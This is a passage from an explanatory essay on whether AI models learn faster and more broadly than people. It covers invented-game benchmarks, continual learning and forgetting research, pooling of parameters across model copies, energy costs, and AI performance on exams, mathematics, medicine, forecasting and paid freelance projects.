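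Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It described each game in a kind of algebra that it invented as it went along, recording where objects were, what each control did, and which moves to make next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two moving parts. When the foundation separately gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols' movements.

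This is hard to explain as recognition. The foundation requires every game to differ from known video games and from the others in the set, and a model that only matched each game to one in its training would not need to find out what the controls do. OpenAI could have trained Astra on many invented games, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. Lake and Baroni's small network had also practised that way, and it still had to learn each new language from its examples. People also come to the games with practice, often from years of playing others.

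The model was much more expensive. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. The foundation paid people about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that works out as follows:

- Pay per finished game: $12.78 / 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35.
- Ratio: $315 / $35 = 9.

Astra therefore cost about nine times as much as a person per finished game, or somewhat less if people finish fewer of the harder private games. The foundation points out that people's pay mostly covers their time. It estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, although that leaves out the cost of keeping the rest of the person alive.

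During pretraining, models need vastly more experience than people do. On these games, Astra needed about half as much experience as people did but used far more computation. Developers can use more computation whenever examples are scarce and computing power is not, so the extra computation doesn't weaken Hinton's claim, which was about speed. It does count against Astra if intelligence is defined to include how much energy or money a learner uses.

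### Where the human edge remains

Hinton's fourth step was premature in 2023. It held for tasks close to what models had read about, but GPT-4 was worse than people at learning Lake and Baroni's invented language, and as late as May 2026 the leading models could barely make sense of an unfamiliar game. Since September 2026 it has also held for new rules in small, self-contained worlds with no limit on thinking time, where the best models learn from less experience than the typical person who succeeds. The score is capped slightly above the human baseline, which is a median, so we can't tell from these results how Astra compares with the best human players.

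There is less evidence on learning from books, and it is older. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched one person at translating in one direction, mostly by using example sentences, and models have improved a lot since. It would be surprising if people still learned faster from books, but the published comparison doesn't settle whether they do.

The claim is mostly untested on messier material. The foundation says its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A new employee has to learn from colleagues who disagree, from results that arrive months later and from mistakes that nobody points out. Physical skills also take practice. LeCun's teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, and a model cannot replace that practice with thinking time while the car is moving. An employee or a driver also has to remember the lesson the next day, whereas a model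 that has learned a game from its input keeps nothing once that input is gone.

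## Does new learning last, and what does copying add?

A model loses what it learns from its input by the next session. An employee who forgot each day's work overnight would be of limited use, however quickly they learned. So even if a trained model learns as fast as a person, it may not improve with experience as a person does.

### Why a model doesn't grow into a job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, made this objection in a June essay. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work 5 out of 10 and found that impressive, but it never improved. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves.

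He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student had one attempt, and the teacher then sent them away and wrote instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play from those instructions, however good they became.

Patel accepted that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few of a model's bad paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Automatic summaries kept only part of what a model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, though by November 2026 he expected faster progress.

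Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that the difference was one of degree. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could do the same through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each adjustment, but were improving at both.

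In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observed that developers were trying to build many skills into their models before release. He argued that this made little sense if a model that learns as people do was close. But building in skills could be a sensible stopgap even if such a model is close, so the practice is weak evidence about how far away it is.

### Notes and searchable records

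The easiest way to make a lesson last is to write it down. A model can keep notes, or a program can save every conversation and search the records for relevant passages, which researchers call retrieval. Either way, the text goes into the next session's input and the model's parameters stay the same. Written records work well for facts such as a client's address, but badly for skills that nobody can fully put into words. Keeping everything in the input also soon becomes impractical. A new employee who took in a million words a month would reach about 8 million tokens in six months, 32 times as much as Gemini 1.5 Pro was given to learn Kalamang.

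*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models improve with experience in six kinds of work, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing strategy games. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. A model that remembers such quirks needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and reformat some columns, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

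Each model does the work twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a model scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, so its gain is 25%. The best gain was 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved by keeping the whole history in its input. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. A more elaborate system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Models often failed to correct an early error even after feedback showed that it was wrong.

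These figures date from June 2026, before memory features helped leading models master the games in ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may well gain more here too. Nobody knows the best possible score on many of these tasks, so a gain of 25.4% doesn't mean a quarter of what a person would learn.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so what the model learns remains after the input is cleared. But it can also destroy old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. Learning the second set of sums ruined the network's performance on the first. The earlier example of the bear at the river shows why. When the bear's network learned by backpropagation not to expect the sound of water, it weakened a connection that its expectation of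 salmon also depended on.

Pretraining mostly avoids the problem by mixing subjects together, so the network keeps returning to old material. Developers can imitate this with rehearsal, which mixes earlier material into new training. People may do something similar. James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so retains earlier learning.

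*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured the effect of rehearsal in a language model. After five later rounds of training, the model retained 19.3% of the first task without rehearsal and 84.8% with it. Even with rehearsal, the model recalled less when it learned in stages. It recalled 61.2% of 3,000 facts when it learned them all at once, but 31.0% when it learned them in stages with rehearsal. Without rehearsal, it recalled only about a fifth as many as when it learned them all at once. The model also lost some of its general abilities. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points over a sequence of six tasks.

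Rehearsal needs some of the old material, which a company may no longer have. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) had the model generate inputs similar to a few surviving examples, then recorded its responses before the new training. During training, they reduced any parameter change that conflicted with those responses. This reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, and within one family of models it recovered a larger share of the lost performance in larger models.

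Another approach changes only a small part of the network. Some models have a large memory table, and each input uses only a few of its rows. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes work which found that training only the rows most relevant to a new fact causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He bases this on the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful neurons. Sutton and colleagues designed it for a related problem, where networks lose the ability to learn anything new after training for a long time. Nobody has yet published such a cure for a large language model.

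### Facts learned in one direction

Even when a model keeps a fact, it may not be able to use it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a particular film. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that when given the film, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than any other. Berglund and colleagues found the same weakness with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

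Much of this comes from how the models learn. When a model learns to predict the end of the sentence about Barrington, its parameters change so that it can get from her name to the film, but it never practises getting from the film to her name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They reduced it by also training models on reversed text in which names stayed intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The curse therefore comes from a particular kind of training rather than from neural networks in general.

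Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether a model can use facts more flexibly when it reads them in its input than when it is fine-tuned on them. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity sentences or put all the sentences in its input. The model had to choose the right name for a description from four options. It was almost always right when the sentences were in its input. The fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names that had come after descriptions in its training.

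The difference between reading statements in the input and fine-tuning on them was smaller on other material. In one test, the researchers used nonsense words. A model that had learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" had to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp, and reading the statements in the input still worked better. The researchers also invented a world of 110 categories, with properties and relations modelled on real animals and objects. In that test, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, probably because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to, it struggled with either method.

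In-context learning is limited because the model handled long inputs poorly, so the researchers gave it only an eighth of the documents in their largest collections. They also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a model read the material in its input and wrote out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that followed from several documents together. Fine-tuning on this enlarged collection worked about as well as having the facts in the input, and in many cases better. A model can therefore turn quick, temporary learning into lasting knowledge by using extra computation to work out what the new facts imply.

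### Turning temporary lessons into lasting ones

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to skills. Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, but the teacher also has a worked example in its input. The student writes an answer without the example, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the probabilities it gives each next token closer to the teacher's. With enough practice, the student no longer needs the example.

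One test asked a model with 7 billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. It succeeded 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one, so the model with an example made a good teacher. The teacher's answers also stayed about twice as close to the model's original behaviour as those of a conventionally fine-tuned model, which reduces forgetting. When the model learned three skills in turn, it kept each one while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

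*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, including an adapted version of self-distillation, on one model with 8 billion parameters. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. Only self-distillation left all three scores at least as high as before training. GEPA, a method that revises the model's instructions rather than its parameters, improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that improvement when it moved on to biology.

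The researchers then gave the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and tested it on other facts that had not. With self-distillation, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. No method did well on every kind of change. A type of reinforcement learning called GRPO did better than self-distillation on the Wikipedia test, but worse than most methods when the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where feedback is noisy.

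Results were more encouraging on a realistic sequence of office tasks, in which the model had to carry out chains of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Before fine-tuning, the model failed every three-step chain. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains but only 6.7% of the ten-step chains.

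Updating the parameters continuously during use would come closest to learning on the job. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested this by changing some of a model's parameters as it read a document, then asking questions with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. A model with 27 billion parameters answered 87% of one set of questions with the whole document in view. With only the last 2,000 tokens, it answered 40% without the updates and 38% with them. A single update on a new fact also had no measurable effect. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models need hundreds of exposures to store facts densely.

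Models in 2026 can therefore learn things that last, but more slowly and less reliably than they learn from the input. Most of these studies used small open models, and larger ones may forget less. The evidence is still far from showing that a model can keep improving for years as an employee can, so Hinton's fourth step holds for learning speed but not yet for learning that accumulates.

### How copies learn together

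Hinton's fifth step is that copying a network could make up for this. A company can run thousands of copies of one network on different machines and give each copy different data. Each copy computes a change to its parameters, and then all of them apply the average change.

A network with two parameters shows how this works. Its output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second, and both parameters start at 1. The first copy studies an example with inputs 1 and 0 and a correct output of 3. The second studies one with inputs 0 and 1 and a correct output of 5. With a step size of 0.5, they make these changes:

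| | Change to *a* | Change to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | +1 | 0 |
| Second copy | 0 | +2 |
| Average, which both copies apply | +0.5 | +1 |

Both copies now have *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2. The first copy's answer to the second example has risen from 1 to 2, although it was never trained on that example. After ten such rounds, *a* is about 2.9 and *b* about 4.8, close to the correct values of 3 and 5.

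One network that studied both examples and averaged the corrections would have ended up with exactly the same parameters. Averaging therefore saves a lot of time, but it doesn't get more out of each example. If each copy could process 10,000 tokens a second in training, one copy would need 49 years to get through Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, while a thousand would need 18 days. Copying thus helps give the models the extra experience behind their greater knowledge.

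In a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, Hinton drew a comparison with a thousand students who each take a different course, according to notes by Stellar Moments. If the students could share connection strengths, each would know the content of all thousand courses after a few years.

### A hundred bits against a trillion

People can't do this because they share knowledge mainly through language. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. This agrees with Zheng and Meister's figures of about 100 bits for a 20-word sentence, which takes a skilled typist ten seconds to type. Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average their changes, or ten billion times as much as a sentence carries.

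| Message | Bits | At 10 bits per second | Over a 100-gigabit network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-word sentence | 100 | 10 seconds | a billionth of a second |
| One exchange between copies, by Hinton's estimate | 10¹² | 3,200 years | 10 seconds |
| A trillion parameters at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 51,000 years | under 3 minutes |

Hinton has also put the advantage lower. The abstract in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes digital networks as "millions of times" more efficient at sharing information, and at Queen's he said billions. These figures describe the size of the messages, which can be much larger than the amount of new information in them. If a copy reads 1,000 tokens before the next exchange, at 17 bits per token, that text contains at most 17,000 bits. The copy's proposed changes may fill a trillion numbers, but they cannot give the other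 copies more new information than the text would have.

The copies could therefore send each other the text instead, but then every copy would have to read all of it. Averaging saves this study time. Time also limits how much people can learn, since they can download a library in minutes but would need many lifetimes to read it.

The advantage of copying is clearest when one network has already finished learning. Copying its parameters to another machine transfers everything it has learned in a few minutes, without any further training. We can't copy a surgeon's brain, so every new surgeon has to train for years.

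### Where pooling stops working

Averaging works only if the same parameter does the same job in every copy. Suppose two networks each have two middle neurons. In the first network, neuron 1 passes on the first input and the output multiplies it by 3, while neuron 2 passes on the second input and the output multiplies it by −1. The second network does the same calculation with the two neurons swapped. If the inputs are 2 and 1, both networks give 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, but a network with the average of their parameters gives 3. Two companies' models therefore can't combine their knowledge by averaging, even if they are the same size, just as two people can't.

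Copies of the same model also drift apart if they learn separately for too long, though how long they can go depends on the method. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained eight copies of a small language model and had them share their changes only every 500 steps. The result was as good as when the copies shared changes constantly.

What copies learn in everyday use is harder to pool than what they learn in training. Most deployed models do not change their parameters while they work, so the copies have no changes to average. A developer can collect conversations and train the next version on them, but customers may not agree to share confidential work. Many lessons also conflict: if one customer wants long sentences and another wants short ones, averaging the changes may cancel both lessons. Patel's editor is useful because they know one particular podcast, and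 a network that serves everyone would have to keep that knowledge separate from what it learns about other podcasts.

Copies that read similar web pages also learn much the same thing, and averaging their changes mostly removes random error. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred copies reduce it only tenfold. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2018 that beyond a certain number of examples per update, adding more hardly speeds up training.

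These limits would matter less if developers solved continual learning. Patel pointed out that a model able to learn on the job could combine what all its copies learned, so one AI would be learning almost every job in the world at once. He thought it might quickly become a superintelligence without any better algorithm. Greenblatt replied that this could take longer if learning efficiently from each example takes a lot of computation.

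### Mortal computation and its energy bill

Sharing knowledge between digital copies depends on every machine doing exactly the same calculation. In a May 2023 Cambridge lecture, Hinton contrasted this with mortal computing, in which knowledge is lost when the analog chip that holds it stops working (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). In an analog chip, the current through a component is the voltage multiplied by how easily the component conducts, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The chip can therefore use physics to do an artificial neuron's multiplications and additions with very little energy.

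But no two analog chips are exactly alike. A network that learns on one adapts to that chip's flaws, so the same settings would work badly on another. Backpropagation is also difficult because it needs exact connection strengths, which may be unknown on an analog chip. Knowledge can be transferred from an older chip to a newer one only by training the newer one to imitate the older one's outputs, and Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

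A digital network survives as long as someone keeps a copy of its parameters and a machine that can run them. Gardels, reporting on Hinton's Romanes Lecture at Oxford, gives this as part of his reason for expecting digital intelligence to prevail. The price is energy. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters needed 30.84 million hours of work by chips rated at 700 watts each:

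- Training Llama: 30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours.
- A brain from birth to about 32: 20 watts × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 5,600 kilowatt-hours.

By this estimate, training the model took as much energy as about 3,900 brains use in 32 years, not counting cooling. But people can copy the finished model as often as they like. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy would be 216 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in about eleven hours.

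After training, the brain's advantage in energy may disappear. Training Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, at 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that efficiency, Kimi K2 would need only 0.4 watts to produce text at the pace of speech. Chips are less efficient at producing text than at training, but even with ten times the energy use, Kimi K2 would need 4 watts. But a model that writes out long hidden reasoning uses much more, and the brain's 20 watts also power sight, movement and everything else it does.

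Engineers may be able to make digital chips more efficient without giving up copying. Much of a digital chip's energy goes into moving parameters between memory and the circuits that multiply them. A chip that stored and multiplied parameters in the same place could save some of that energy while keeping the parameters readable. Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but it has not yet done so.

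### Culture as the human way of pooling

People also pool what they learn, although no two brains are alike. They teach, write and specialise, and a discovery can outlive the person who made it. At Landauer's rate, 8 billion people remember about 8 × 10¹⁸ bits between them, at least two million times what a trillion-parameter model can store. Most of this is duplicated or private, but comparing a model with one person still leaves out a large part of human knowledge.

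Language carries few bits, but people can choose which ones to send. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, told his colleagues to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour. The instruction fits in one sentence, and the death rate on his ward fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. A student who hears such a sentence benefits from years of work without repeating it, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

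The same case shows how slowly new knowledge can spread through a culture. Many doctors rejected Semmelweis's advice, and hospitals took decades to adopt it, whereas a company can update every copy of a model in a day. But rapid updating spreads mistakes just as quickly, and identical copies are likely to miss the same errors, while doctors who doubted a claim could test it independently.

Digital networks still rely on this older way of pooling knowledge, since most of what language models know comes from text that people wrote. Models can also exchange knowledge with each other through text, even when they are too different to average their parameters. Digital networks therefore have two ways to share knowledge, while people have only one.

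## Are AI systems already broader than any human mind?

Hinton's conclusion is about intelligence, which depends on breadth as well as learning speed. A model could be broader than a human mind in at least three senses. It could be competent in more subjects than any one person, do at least as well as a typical adult in every mental ability, or match the best expert in every field. In late 2026, the best models are competent in more subjects than any person, but they still lack an ability that nearly every adult has, and they match the best experts in only some fields.

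"AI" can also mean one model or many. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. Crediting Astra with both steps would overstate what that model did.

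### More subjects than any one person

Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script, and another is about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026).

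| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | early 2025 | 4.1% |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | September 2026 | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | November 2026 | 74.2% |

The table exaggerates the progress somewhat. The exam's makers rejected every question that models could answer, which forced the first scores to be low, and the 2026 models could use tools, which the earlier ones could not. Some official answers are also doubtful. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

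Nobody has given the whole exam to a group of people, so there is no human score to compare with these. But about 41% of the questions are on mathematics, so a mathematician who answered all of those correctly and nothing else would score well below Fable.

Exams test only short answers, so longer pieces of work are a useful check. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Fable on several unrelated projects. It turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. It also screened 22 business ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced that plan. Fable then rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that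 the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a page on each of 35 major works. Mollick thought this would have taken people months.

One professor's trials agree with the exam results and with estimates of how much a large model can store, though they were not a controlled study. No person is known to cover as many subjects as these models do, so the models are broader in that sense, at least among subjects that people write about.

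### As good as a typical adult at everything

A person who knows far fewer subjects than a model can still have abilities that the model lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for such gaps. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together.

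| Ability | Example of what it requires | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Following the plot of a film | 2 | 4 |
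| Storing long-term memories | Recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Judging whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Drawing circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is worth up to 10 points, divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, finding a rule from examples is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people believe 2, planning 1 and adapting to feedback 1. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a new model with the best tests available, but two graders may disagree.

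GPT-5 missed 43 points, and the largest single loss was the ten points for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this weakness to amnesia and warn that a model with 90 points and no lasting memory would still be severely limited. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores, not just the total.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that autumn's models have no official score. Those models would probably do better on reasoning, since they can now learn the rules of unfamiliar games. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article in AI Frontiers, names vision and continual learning as the hardest remaining problems.

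A 2026 model's memory score would depend on the rules. The model can keep notes and reread them the next day, as a person with a diary can. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and searchable records as workarounds that hide the missing ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition leaves such choices to whoever applies it, including under what conditions to test memory, how much weight to give each ability and how to adapt human tests to machines.

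A full score also represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, including calculus, which is far above the level of a typical adult. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for models but not for people. A current model might well have a higher total than most adults, but it would not be their equal in every ability. New employees usually get better at their jobs over months, and no model has been shown to do so.

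### Bodies and physical skill

The ten abilities leave out most physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces them to a list of 16 human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the opposite choice and gives movement and sensation half the weight:

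generality = 0.5 × average score for thinking + 0.5 × score for sensing and moving

A model with perfect scores for thinking and zero for moving would get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The same model would do very well under the ten-ability definition.

Older ideas of machine intelligence often included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. In a later proposal, the coffee test, a robot must go into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Language models cannot do this by themselves.

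Machines are generally weak at physical tasks, but driving is a partial exception. Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a human driver, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for people driving in the same areas and found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. But Waymo's system only drives, so it adds to what machines can do collectively without making any single system broader.

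Whether movement counts as a mental ability depends partly on the definition. Stephen Hawking could hardly move and was intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require movement. But the brain plans movements and adjusts them when a cup slips, and most adults do this well. If "every mental ability" includes controlling movement, models are further from matching a typical adult.

### As good as the best expert in every field

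The best evidence that models can match top experts comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems with definite answers, and the research group Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 has no human baseline, but in 2025 Epoch tested about 40 mathematicians and other experts on 23 easier problems from the benchmark. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The time limit held the teams back, so these figures are weak evidence of what a specialist could do in a month.

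Open problems are a better comparison, because specialists have often worked on them for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and proportions. For example, turning a globe moves most of its points but leaves those on the axis where they are. The axis is an invariant subspace, which means that the rule may move points within it but never out of it.

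In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex-number coordinates, every operator has an invariant line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space used in quantum mechanics, has an invariant subspace. This subspace may be much larger than a line, but it must contain the limits of its own sequences and can't be just the zero point or the entire space. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

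These results show that models can do what the best specialists had failed to do, but not how often, because the companies haven't published a full list of the problems their models failed to solve.

Medicine has a direct comparison with people. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, so they had to decide what to find out as well as what it meant. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results:

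| Cases | AI system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases, but they were generalists, and hospitals would normally send such patients to specialists. The study also did not require anyone to examine a frightened patient or notice a smell. It therefore shows that the system was better than ordinary doctors at diagnosing simulated patients, not that it was better than the best doctor in each specialty.

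Forecasting tests AI systems against stronger human competitors. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events and receive points once the outcome is known. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time any had won. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson calls this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. About a year earlier, the gap was 20 points. The bots have roughly caught up with the professionals as a group but have not passed them.

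### Paid projects

AI models do less well when they have to deliver a finished product. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animations, architectural plans, games and audio editing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

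The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Mazeika and colleagues found that poor quality was the most common problem in the 2025 agents' failures, at about 46%, followed by incomplete work at 36%. Some agents delivered empty or corrupt files. Others cut videos short, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for Fable, so we don't know whether its failures are subtler.

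Fable succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, falling short of a paid professional on most of them, so it does not match the best expert in every field. But each project was judged against the work of a different specialist. An architect who also had to compose music, animate a cartoon and program a game would probably succeed on far fewer than 41% of the projects. The score is therefore evidence that Fable has a wider range than any one freelancer.

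### Uneven ability

Researchers call the abilities of AI models "jagged" because a model may do very well on one task and badly on another that seems easier. For example, many people finished the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in May 2026 no leading model could play them.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Many human shopkeepers also lose money, but paying rent and scheduling staff are basic tasks.

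Huxiu also reports that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate was 80%. Even 80% is low for many jobs. A project with ten stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Knowing more facts does not always make a model more trustworthy. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on its factual knowledge test, but did worse than other leading models at avoiding made-up answers.

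In Mollick's trials, Fable's failures were mostly in taste. Its first version of Auden's course was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. It also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems confidently without drawing on what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of a complaint but identified none of them on its own. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model or the instructions, since a person might also have misunderstood such an open-ended request.

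Gaps like these can close quickly. By November, Fable 5.2 did well on the games that every model had failed in May. A list of failures is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit, even when it is good evidence about a particular model.

### Does a human test measure the same ability in a model?

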